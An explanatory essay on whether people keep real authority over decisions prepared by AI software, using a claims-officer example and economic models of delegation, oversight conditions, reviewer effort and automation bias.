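# Keeping people in real control of decisions as AI takes over cognitive work

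## What is the difference between having the final say and having control?

Human oversight of automated decisions means having people watch, check and correct what software does, so that its mistakes do less harm. Banks, hospitals, employers and armies use software that recommends or makes decisions, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight where the risks are high. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The paper also warns that bad design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

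Suppose a health insurer's customer claims for a back operation. Software collects the policy, the surgeon's letter and the customer's earlier claims, estimates that the policy does not cover the operation, and drafts a refusal. A claims officer reads a half-page summary and clicks "approve". Her click is a sign-off, meaning a person's approval of a decision that a system has proposed or prepared. Rejecting the draft and paying the claim would have been an override, and the share of drafts she rejects or changes is her override rate. The company's rules give her the decision, but whether she really makes it depends on things outside the rules, such as how many files she has that day and whether she can open the surgeon's letter.

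### Formal and real authority

Economists described this gap long before such software was common. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Their examples all involve people: shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals. The difference comes from information. A boss can always reverse her subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants.

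In their model a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) face several projects that look alike until someone investigates. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E, the agent with probability e, and better odds cost each of them more effort. An informed principal picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, above 0 and at most 1, measures how far their interests agree. She accepts his proposal, because some of the other projects would hurt her and she cannot tell which. Her expected payoff is therefore:

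EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort

The agent has real authority in a share (1 − E)e of all cases. In this model, an uninformed principal rubber-stamps because it is the best option available, not out of laziness.

We can apply the model to the claims officer as principal and the software as agent, using invented numbers. The software always has a recommendation (e = 1), following it gives her 95% of what an ideal decision would (α = 0.95), and she has time to understand one file in ten (E = 0.1). She signs every decision but makes only 10% of them herself, and the software's recommendation determines the other 90%. In the model, her reward for looking harder is (1 − eα)B for each unit of extra probability that she understands the file. That reward is B without the software and 0.05B with it. Better recommendations therefore give her less reason to check them, even if she is perfectly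 rational. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, also makes her less likely to check.

The comparison has limits because Aghion and Tirole's agent is a person with a career, who puts less work into finding good projects if his boss keeps overruling him. Much of their paper concerns how much control she should give up to keep him trying. Overriding software doesn't discourage it. Software also gets no perks from the projects it recommends, so α falls below 1 because of its errors and whatever target the insurer or the vendor gave it.

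Even an uninformed principal can sometimes keep some control. Aghion and Tirole describe a variant in which she approves nothing until the agent provides checkable evidence that rules out the worst option. The insurer could similarly require every draft refusal to quote the policy clause it relies on. The officer would then regain some real authority without having to read the whole file.

### What moves authority to the better informed party

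Overload is the most familiar reason that people with the final say lack control. A boss with many subordinates learns less about each project and approves some she would have rejected had she known more. Surprisingly, in the model, the boss of the best-run firm is always overloaded, because this lets her credibly promise not to interfere. That result depends on the subordinate's initiative, so it doesn't justify an insurer giving one officer 300 files a day.

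Similarly, when a decision is urgent, the principal investigates only briefly, or not at all if α is high enough. Her control also depends on when she joins the process. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document usually have to accept it. A claims officer who first sees a case after the refusal has been drafted is in much the same position.

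Adding more superiors has mixed effects. If several superiors share the benefit of checking, each has a reason to leave it to the others. But many people each doing a little checking can sometimes find more than one person would. Superiors who want different things may veto more often, or the subordinate may play them off against each other.

Good performance measurement also shifts real authority to subordinates, since a boss who can pay for results has less need to inspect the work. Aghion and Tirole cite the business historian Alfred Chandler's account of General Electric in the 1980s, where head office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses but gave close attention to aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, where such incentives were harder to design. An insurer that stops reading files because its software has a good accuracy score similarly shifts real authority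 to the software.

A superior may also have a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. Aghion and Tirole insist that this differs from rubber-stamping, because she chooses to give up the small decisions. Both kinds of superior leave a long record of approvals, which makes real authority hard to measure from outside. One method is to count how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. The rate at which an officer overrides software is also hard to interpret. A low rate may mean that she never reads the files, that the software is nearly always right, or that its developers have already trained it on her past rejections.

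### The four steps of a decision

The officer can lose control well before she makes a choice. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided work with information into four steps: gathering the information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each step to a different degree. In the claims office, the software gathers and analyses the information, and the officer still chooses the action, but with a draft answer already on her screen.

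On an organisation chart, she makes the final decision, but she bases it on a summary she did not write. Suppose the software failed to collect a second letter, in which the surgeon explains that the operation was an emergency. Nothing on her screen would look wrong, and she would refuse the claim in good faith even though she had the authority to pay it.

Even complete information can be presented in a way that biases a decision. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant. The score draws the judge's attention to the evidence that fits it, which makes the judge more likely to rate the risk as high.

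Handing over the early steps can also improve decisions. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that cut the possible answers down to a short list, built to contain the right answer with at least a chosen probability. The system acts alone if the list has only one entry; otherwise, a person picks from it. On certain tasks, this restriction made the joint decisions more accurate. The person still has less control, and some of what they lose passes to whoever chose the probability.

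### In, on and over the loop

The usual labels for human involvement describe a person's position in the process. A human in the loop approves each decision, as the claims officer does. If she were on the loop, the software would send out refusals by itself while she watched and could step in. A human over the loop would be a manager who set aims and limits, such as never letting the software refuse emergency surgery, and reviewed the results in bulk.

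The meaning of "on the loop" varies. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, it includes arrangements in which staff review some of a tool's actions shortly after they happen. Gaube and colleagues make a related distinction between real-time and systemic oversight. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient provides real-time oversight, while a designer who tracks a model's performance over many cases and eventually retrains it provides systemic oversight.

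The three positions do not form a scale from most control to least. *Beyond Automation* points out that a process with a human formally in the loop may still be machine-led in practice if clinicians lack the time, authority and information to challenge its outputs. A manager over the loop might change thousands of outcomes by rewriting one refusal rule, while an officer who approves every refusal might change none. But the manager can't tell from monthly totals when the rule handles one customer's unusual case badly.

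### Conditions for meaningful control

Control depends on more than position. In 2026, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen proposed four conditions for it in medicine. As Duke Health's *Comment* summarises them, a clinician needs knowledge of the system, enough time to check what it produces, the authority to dispute its advice and the practical ability to step in. The last two are easy to confuse. If the rules let the claims officer pay a claim that the software would refuse, she has the authority to do so, but she lacks the practical ability if the payment screen accepts only claims that the software has passed.

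Sterz and colleagues propose a different set of four conditions. The person needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and how to reduce it. She needs self-control to decide on a course of action and follow it through. She also needs fitting intentions, which means she has to want to do the job. They rule out "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or taking actions that the workplace ignores by default.

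The two lists partly overlap. Knowledge matches epistemic access, and practical ability belongs under causal power. Van de Sande and colleagues treat time as a separate condition, whereas Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that weakens the other conditions. A reviewer with a few seconds cannot learn enough, and she cannot use an override option that disappears in a split second. The medical list has no direct counterpart to self-control or intentions, which looks like an omission. A person watching a fleet of driverless vehicles may be so bored that her mind wanders. An officer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful refusal stand because she expects trouble explaining herself. Both could fail in these ways even with all the knowledge, time, authority and practical ability they need.

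For Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. If the officer lacked one of them, it would be a mistake to hold her responsible for a wrongful refusal. People seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. Organisations can nevertheless hold people responsible who have lost the means to carry out their duty. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, which uses the discharge of newborn babies from hospital as its test case, found that professionals stayed responsible for the final record after software took over the drafting. Staff who noticed or reported a problem did not necessarily control the final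 decision.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), a philosophical paper from the debate over autonomous weapons, gives a wider account of control, because it does not require a person to be involved in each decision. It sets two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The paper illustrates failure with a program that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The program classified its pictures correctly, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Tracing fails if the programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its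 use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do.

On this view, an autonomous weapon could in principle stay under human control without a person approving each attack. The roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro, among others, disagrees, holding that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the critics about the weapons of their day, and doubt that commanders could in practice weigh everything that existing procedures require them to.

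Their account implies that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war does have control of it, an uncomfortable consequence that they accept. By the same reasoning, an insurer that deliberately tunes its software to refuse valid claims has control over the refusals, while the officer who signs them may have none. Saying that a human is in control therefore settles little without specifying which human.

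### Would a different judgment have changed the outcome?

One test of any of these arrangements is whether the outcome would have been different if the person had judged differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use similar conditionals, which they take from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that someone knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false.

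Suppose the claims officer had decided that the policy covers the back operation. If the payment screen would have blocked her, or a supervisor would have routinely reversed her decision, she has only formal authority. If the money would have gone out, her judgment does affect the outcome, but we still need to know whether the facts of the case affect her judgment. For example, the surgeon might have written that the operation was an emergency. If that letter would never have appeared on her screen, it could not have changed her decision. She can then approve or deny payment, but she doesn't control whether the right customers get paid.

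For a manager over the loop, the test is whether a different rule would have produced different refusals. Where two officers must both agree before a claim is paid, one officer's change of mind may alter nothing, so the test has to cover the pair. An officer who reads every file can pass the test even if she agrees with every refusal. A colleague who signs everything without reading it fails, but their override rates are the same, so only cases that the software gets wrong will show the difference between them.

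## Does automating thought shift authority in a way that automating physical labour did not?

A steam shovel does the work of many men with spades, but the foreman still decides where the trench goes, knows what it is for and can see whether it runs straight. A claims officer, by contrast, depends on her software to understand the case.

Some people think that automating thought shifts authority in a new way because it takes over earlier steps of a decision, while automating physical labour takes over only the last of the four, carrying it out. A machine that replaces analysis supplies the information, the options and often the evaluation of each option. If real authority follows information, as Aghion and Tirole argue, the foreman keeps it when the steam shovel does the digging, but the officer loses much of it to the claims software.

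The mathematician Norbert Wiener made a similar distinction in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had predicted that machines might come to control mankind. Wiener thought the machines of Butler's time were far less dangerous than later ones because they "involved only power". Newer machines also did some thinking and communicating, so people could no longer assume that they could step in whenever they liked. He compared this to a Roman owning a clever Greek philosopher as a slave. The master wanted his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but a slave that clever must often have ended up directing his master.

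### Speed and the cost of checking

Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but he worried that they would understand it too late. He described a checkers program that learned from its past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. If a machine like that did something harmful, an off switch would help its owner only if he knew when to use it. Wiener compared an owner without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls because he cannot sense the position of his limbs.

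However, two of Wiener's examples involve physical machines. One is a car that hits a wall before the driver can react. The other is a bottle factory that bankrupts its owner because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The argument from speed therefore applies to anything that acts faster than the people watching it can react, whether it automates physical or mental work. An insurer could also slow its software down by holding every refusal for a week, though a company that bought the software to settle claims quickly has an obvious reason not to.

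The time needed to check the work separates the two kinds of automation somewhat better. A foreman can measure a trench in a small fraction of the time it took to dig. To check whether a policy covers an operation, the officer may have to read the policy, the surgeon's letter and the earlier claims, which is most of the work the software was meant to save. If this takes her 20 minutes, she can check 24 files in an eight-hour day. That is 80% of her files if she receives 30 a day, but only 10% if the software lets the insurer send her 240, even though her formal authority is the same.

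*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents produced, and reading is usually quicker than checking. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. The agents also spent more time waiting for people than working. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If idle agents cost little, a company could afford to let them wait while someone checks their work properly.

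Some intellectual work is easier to check than some physical work. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, while a crack in a weld may show up only on an X-ray. Engineers described in Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* tended to hand over to AI tasks that were easy to check, boring or low-stakes. Physical work is probably easier to check on average, because the result is often visible, but the difference is one of degree.

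### How factory workers lost authority

The history of factories suggests that automating physical work shifted authority too, although the contrast between physical and cognitive automation assumes it did not.

In *Shop Management* (1903), the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor proposed moving all possible brain work from the shop floor to a planning department. Machinists then knew more about cutting metal than their managers did. A machinist chose his own tool, speed and depth of cut, so he had considerable control over how long a job took. Taylor and his colleagues spent years measuring how metal cuts, and turned the results into slide rules. A planner could use these to work out the right settings and write them on an instruction card. Managers had always had formal authority over the pace of work, and with the slide rules they gained more of the real authority.

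The machinist still cut the metal, so Taylor had mechanised part of the thinking but not the physical work. His planning department is more like the claims software than the steam shovel is.

Harry Braverman built a general theory on this history in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers under capitalism separate the planning of work from its execution, and that machinery lets them separate the two further. Critics replied that he underestimated workers' resistance and the new skills that machines required.

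David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984) describes two ways to automate the same machine tool. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded his movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the movements from a drawing. Both methods could automate the making of later parts, but record-playback still relied on the machinist's skill, while numerical control moved the planning to the office. American industry adopted numerical control, with money from the Air Force, and Noble argued that managers' desire for control was an important reason. It was probably not the only one, since numerical control could also produce complicated aircraft parts that were very hard to make by hand. Managers gained less control than they had hoped, because tapes contained mistakes and shops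 still needed operators who knew when to intervene.

Shoshana Zuboff found that computers could either increase or reduce workers' authority. For *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), she studied workplaces that included pulp and paper mills, where operators had judged the pulp by its look and feel. Computerisation moved them to control rooms, where they read numbers from screens. They could no longer use much of their old skill, but they could have learned from the screens how the whole plant worked, which had been managers' knowledge. Zuboff used the word "informate" for this second effect. Whether operators benefited depended largely on their managers, many of whom did not want to share what they knew.

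### Does authority now leave people altogether?

In all these cases, authority moved from one group of people to another. When a machinist lost control of his cutting speeds, a planner or a programmer gained it, and the machinist could argue with that person or go on strike. AI may differ because nobody gains the authority the officer loses.

Taylor's planners recorded what they learned in tables that other people could read, and conventional business software follows rules that somebody wrote down. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, distinguish this codifiable knowledge from tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and cannot fully put into words. Robots automate codifiable manual work and enterprise software automates codifiable cognitive work, but AI can also do cognitive work that depends on tacit knowledge. It learns from examples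 and stores the result in numerical parameters that people cannot simply read. An insurer that trains software on its best officers' decisions can therefore copy their skill without any manager learning how they did it. Wiener had earlier warned that automatic programming would leave both designers and operators without an effective understanding of how a machine reached its conclusions.

But somebody still chooses the software, sets its targets and decides how many files each officer gets. Authority over the insurer's general policy moves up to those people, much as it moved to Taylor's planning department. Authority over individual cases is more likely to disappear. A planner could show a machinist the calculation behind the speed on his card, but when a customer asks why the insurer refused her claim, there may be nobody who knows, even though somebody signed the refusal. I find this narrower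 difference more convincing than the one between physical and mental work. It also bears on the gradual disempowerment argument, which extends the worry from single firms to whole societies.

### Tools that move decisions down

Tools for thinking can also give authority to people lower in an organisation. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, start from a choice that every worker faces, between learning to solve a problem and asking someone above. Workers learn the commonest problems first. Learning to handle one more kind of problem costs an amount a. It saves some requests for help, each of which takes h of a manager's time. If f is how often the problem comes up and m is the cost of a unit of the manager's time, workers should keep learning until:

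a = h × f × m

Beyond that point, problems are too rare to be worth learning to solve. A technology that makes information easier to obtain lowers *a*, so workers handle rarer problems themselves. A technology that makes communication easier lowers *h*, so workers ask for help sooner and the manager makes more of the decisions.

Bloom and colleagues tested this on manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. They combined their own survey of how firms were organised with commercial data on the technology those firms used. They looked at plant managers' decisions on investment, hiring, new products and sales, and at who chose production workers' tasks and set their pace.

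The results fitted the theory. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning, software that brings a company's data together in one system. Workers had more autonomy where they used computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Managers also had more subordinates where these information technologies were in use. Both workers and plant managers had less autonomy where there were data networks.

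Firms that already trusted their plant managers might have been keener to buy planning software. To account for this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from the birthplace of SAP, the first big supplier of such software, because nearer firms were more likely to have adopted the software. For networks, they used differences in telephone and data costs caused by national regulation. Both checks supported the view that the technology caused the change in autonomy.

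Computer-assisted manufacturing grew out of numerical control, yet it appears here as a source of autonomy for workers. This may be because later machines had their own computers, so people on the shop floor could edit programs that had once come from the office. Whether a technology gives workers more or less authority seems to depend on how firms set it up as well as on what it automates.

The study measured who made decisions, which is not quite the same as who had real authority. A plant manager might have the final say on investment and still follow whatever the planning software showed her. But software of that period mostly gave people information to interpret, whereas AI can give them the answer.

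This difference could be important because the two kinds of software change different terms in the same equation. Software that finds the relevant clause for the claims officer lowers a, because it makes the policy easier for her to understand. Software that tells her to refuse the claim brings h close to zero, like a superior who always answers the phone at once, so she has little reason to learn the policy. A single product could have either effect, depending on whether it shows her the clause or the recommendation first.

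### What happens to the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs build on the same theory of how organisations use knowledge. In their model, everyone has the same amount of time, but some people know more than others. People who know less do routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to people who know more. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described being on the receiving end of such problems in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

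Firms can turn computing power into AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge. Autonomous AI can do routine work and give advice. Non-autonomous AI can only advise, because the technology or the law prevents it from working alone.

If autonomous AI knows about as much as the people who used to do the routine work, the most knowledgeable experts switch to supporting AI production, and some former routine workers move up to solving exceptions. The least knowledgeable people lose out in this case, because they compete with AI and get help from less knowledgeable colleagues than before. If autonomous AI instead knows as much as the experts did, the least knowledgeable people take their hard problems to AI, and some former experts go back to routine work. In this case, the least and most knowledgeable people both gain.

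Non-autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable workers most, because it advises them without competing for their jobs, but total output is lower than with autonomous AI. A law that allowed AI only to advise would therefore reduce inequality but also lower output. Ide and Talamàs use the distinction between autonomous and non-autonomous AI to explain why some studies find that AI mainly helps weaker performers and others that it mainly helps highly skilled workers.

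Their model is about jobs, pay and output, and does not directly cover authority. A junior officer who takes every difficult claim to an expert AI would count as a winner, because she could settle claims that used to go to her supervisor. Although she would have formal authority over more cases, she might have real authority over fewer. Economic gains for people at the bottom of a hierarchy are therefore weak evidence that they have more control.

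### Prediction and judgment

Some economists think people who worry about this shift overlook a part of decision-making that stays with people. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb describe AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. A decision also requires judgment, which they define as working out how good or bad each outcome would be. People exercise this judgment when nobody can write the objective down in advance.

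We can see the division in the insurance example. Let p be the probability that the policy covers the back operation, C the harm done by paying an invalid claim, and D the harm done by refusing a valid one. The expected harm is pD if the officer refuses and (1 − p)C if she pays, so she should pay whenever:

p > C / (C + D)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should pay when p is above 50%. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad, she should pay when p is above 25%. So if the software estimates p at 30%, the right decision depends on how she weighs the two harms, and improving the software's calculations won't settle that.

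Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, had made a related distinction in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). He separated programmed decisions, which are routine enough to follow a set procedure, from nonprogrammed ones, which are new or unusual and which managers handled by judgment and intuition. He thought computers would learn to handle nonprogrammed decisions too, so he did not expect a stable division of labour in which computers did only the routine part.

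The argument from judgment fails if the software gives the officer a verdict without showing her the probability, p. Whoever chose the cut-off between paying and refusing has then already compared the harms, and the officer may not know that there was a comparison to make. Showing her p and letting her set the cut-off would fix this particular problem.

It also fails if software can predict the judgment itself. An insurer with thousands of past decisions could estimate how its officers weigh a wrongful refusal against a wrongful payment, and apply those weights to new claims. The officers' values would still influence outcomes for a while, but nobody would be judging the case at hand, and the weights would go out of date if the officers came to weigh those errors differently.

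A third difficulty is that people may learn what matters by doing the analysis. An officer who has read hundreds of surgeons' letters knows what a wrongful refusal can do to a patient. One who has only seen summaries may have the right to set D but little idea what it should be. In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model, some kinds of judgment also become less valuable as prediction improves, and people hand some decisions to machines even though human input would have made those decisions better.

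### How firms are reorganising work

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said their most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising people's roles. Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) explains that the 66 interviews covered a deliberately wide range of American businesses and were not a representative sample. All of the companies were also customers of Anthropic, which conducted the study.

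Much of what they described fits the argument from judgment. Some companies moved staff to work AI could not do, such as reviewing code and making sales judgments and strategic decisions. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, describes a project manager at a construction company who used to phone every site each morning and write a daily report. An AI agent now does this, and the manager spends the time talking to clients about more important problems. One chief technology officer called Claude a terrible product manager, because deciding which features matter depends on taste. Wilmers and colleagues similarly found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgment over technical expertise.

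Some roles also became broader. Companies combined product management, design, programming and testing in one job, so one person could take a product from start to finish. At a chemical plant, a quality inspector with no programming experience built software to monitor filtration rates. This resembles the downward shift that Bloom and colleagues found, but people who build software this way may be unable to read it, and some did not know they were using a language called Python until Claude told them.

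Other interviews describe situations similar to those in Taylor's machine shops. To automate an expert's work, companies often need the expert to write the instructions and evaluate the results. One employee compared cooperating with such a project to building their own coffin. A legal assistant whose AI-drafted letters impressed two partners refused to tell anyone how he produced them. These employees still have some bargaining power because they know things their managers do not, though five of the companies had dismissed staff who firmly resisted AI. Managers are also gaining information about their workers, and some begin the day with AI-generated reports on each person's workload and error rate.

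The work left to human judgment may change. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, quotes a description of jobs moving toward tasks "that AI can't yet accomplish", which implies that AI may later take over those tasks too. The engineers in *Societal Impacts* kept most design work and questions of taste for themselves, but they were reconsidering the division as models improved. One law firm has tried to ensure that its junior lawyers still develop judgment. AI can now write first drafts of some documents, so the junior lawyers review and revise those drafts with senior ones to gain the experience they used to get from writing.

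Huxiu also describes a company that introduced an AI tool for approving documents, hoping to double its reviewers' speed and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90%. Some reviewers now finish a document in two minutes while others still take more than ten, and managers have considered offering gift cards to encourage faster work. The faster reviewers may be more skilled or may have stopped checking, and a company that rewards only speed will not find out which.

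## Why does a person with the final say stop using it?

A reviewer who approves nearly everything may be lazy, tired or afraid of her manager. Approval may also be her best option, as it is for the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. Whether it is her best option depends on how often she is right and how often the software is.

Suppose that every claim has two possible answers, pay or refuse. The software gives the right one 98% of the time, and the claims officer, working alone, 85% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a file that misleads the software is no more likely than any other to mislead her. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

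(0.98 × 0.15) + (0.02 × 0.85) = 0.147 + 0.017 = 0.164

In 1,000 files, the officer and the software disagree about 164. The software is right in 147 of these, or about 90%, and the officer is right in 17. In another 3 files they agree on the wrong answer, so nothing alerts anyone to the error. If the officer overrode the software every time they disagreed, she would correct 17 errors but introduce 147, and accuracy would fall from 98% to 85%, so a sensible reviewer seldom overrides it.

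She should still override the software sometimes. Her 85% is an average over easy and hard files, and after a phone call to the surgeon she may be almost certain about one of them. If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should trust herself whenever she is more likely than the software to be right about that file. If one mistake is worse, she may have reason to override the software even when she is probably wrong. Suppose valid and invalid claims are equally common, and the software recommends refusing a claim that she thinks should be paid. There is about a 10% chance that the claim is valid, so she should pay it if a wrongful refusal is at least nine times as bad as a wrongful payment.

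The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the officer and the software make errors independently. The officer reads a summary that the software wrote, so a missing letter can lead both to the same wrong answer, and they will agree on wrong answers more often than the calculation implies. But she may also have knowledge that the software lacks, such as how a local hospital words its letters. Her disagreements then deserve more weight, because she is most likely to be right where the software is wrong.

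### Why better software gets less scrutiny

The officer has to put effort into investigating to find the 17 files. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to ask how much effort a person will make when an AI is also working on the problem. In this version, the insurer is the principal, the officer is its agent, and the AI investigates on the insurer's behalf.

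As in the original, the options look alike until someone investigates, and nobody will risk choosing blindly. A neutral option worth nothing is always available. The insurer's favourite is worth B to the insurer and βb to the officer, while the officer's favourite is worth b to her and αB to the insurer. α still measures how well the agent's favourite suits the principal, and β, also above 0 and at most 1, measures the reverse. E is now the AI's capability, the probability that it learns what the options are worth and can recommend the insurer's favourite. The officer learns what they are worth with probability e, at a cost g(e) that rises more and more steeply with e.

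Suppose the officer has formal authority. If she learns what the options are worth, she picks her own favourite. If she does not, she accepts the AI's recommendation when there is one and otherwise chooses the neutral option. Her expected payoff is:

eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

Learning gives her b, but she could expect Eβb just by following the AI. She therefore increases her effort until the cost of a little more equals (1 − Eβ)b. If g(e) is e²/2 and b is 1, the result is:

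e = 1 − Eβ

The AI's choice settles the cases in which it knows the answer and she does not, which is a share (1 − e)E of the total. With β at 0.8, the model gives these results:

| AI capability (E) | Officer's effort (e), and the share of cases she decides from her own knowledge | Share the AI's choice settles | Share in which neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.28 | 65% | 7% |
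| 0.99 | 0.21 | 78% | 1% |

The officer signs every decision in all three rows.

Even with a perfect AI, her effort would be 0.2. She would be looking for chances to choose what she prefers over what the insurer prefers, since there would be no mistakes to find. If her interests matched the insurer's completely (β = 1), she would stop looking. An organisation that hires reviewers who share its goals may therefore get less checking.

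Formal authority still increases the officer's effort. If the AI had the final say, her knowledge would count only when the AI had none, and her effort would fall to 1 − E. With E at 0.9, her effort is 0.28 if she has the final say and 0.10 if the AI does.

A less reliable AI can serve the principal better. If α is 0.9, the insurer's expected payoff without AI is 0.90B. An AI with E at 0.5 reduces it to 0.74B, because the officer's learning falls by more than the AI adds. The payoff returns to 0.90B when E reaches 0.9, and is 0.97B when E is 0.99. But Athey and colleagues show that once E is at least as large as α, the principal always does better by giving the AI the final say.

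They also describe "antagonistic AI", whose recommendations the human dislikes so much that she works harder to avoid them. Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, gives Athey's example of hiring managers who prefer people like themselves. If they keep the final say, an unbiased AI may provoke them into reading every application, but they will use what they learn to argue for the candidates they already favoured.

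The model depends on some strong assumptions. Everyone knows how capable the AI is, and the officer cares only about the outcome and her own effort, so pay, blame and professional pride play no part. In the basic version, the AI makes no recommendation when it cannot determine the answer, whereas real claims software can be confidently wrong. In the version with quadratic costs, an officer without AI would understand every file (e = 1). This is optimistic, so the actual loss of knowledge from using AI is probably smaller than the numbers above.

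*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models handing over work and checking it as separate choices. In the model, some workers hand over everything and check little because this suits them, even though quality falls below what their institution wants. When handing over a task gets more awkward as more of it is handed over, some workers keep part of it, but their interests still differ from the institution's.

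### An experiment with recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people pay less attention to a better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to choose which applicants for a software job to interview, judging them only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. One group worked without AI. The others got AI recommendations that were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and he told them how accurate their AI was. Each recruiter practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 without feedback.

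Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it 74% of the time, and those with the 75% AI followed it 53% of the time. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent roughly 10 seconds more, while the 85% AI made no clear difference. These results fit the prediction that people put in less effort when the AI is better, although the number of times they clicked to reveal more information did not differ significantly.

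The evidence that the worse AI led to better decisions is much weaker. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, about 75.4% with the 75%-accurate AI, and about 74.4% with the 85%-accurate AI. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). The group with the worse AI did score higher on a 10-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence (p ≈ 0.05).

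Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, thinks the recruiters with the better AI gave their own opinions too much weight. They would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74% if they had followed every recommendation. His view is supported by a calculation that, if errors are independent, an AI that is right 85% of the time is right in about 68% of its disagreements with a recruiter who is right 72% of the time. Even the recruiters with the nearly perfect AI followed it only 85% of the time, and their accuracy was about 85%.

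Collins also points out that the instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". This wording, rather than the numbers, could have caused the effect. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more hopeful about the difference in time.

In Dell'Acqua's own model, a reviewer can learn the right answer for certain by making an effort, but she does so only when the AI leaves her in enough doubt. A more precise AI leaves her in doubt less often, so the accuracy of their joint decisions can fall as the AI improves, before rising again as it approaches perfection. In the experiment, however, recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so effort did not bring certainty. Making an AI worse to keep people attentive helps only if their extra attention corrects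 more errors than the worse AI adds.

### Automation bias

So far, the reviewer has been weighing pros and cons, though sometimes badly. Automation bias can make her defer more than this would justify. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. It produces two kinds of error, a distinction that *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces to a 1997 analysis by Parasuraman and Victor Riley. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, such as when the claims officer refuses a valid claim on the software's advice. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning, such as when she misses an obvious fraud that the software didn't flag.

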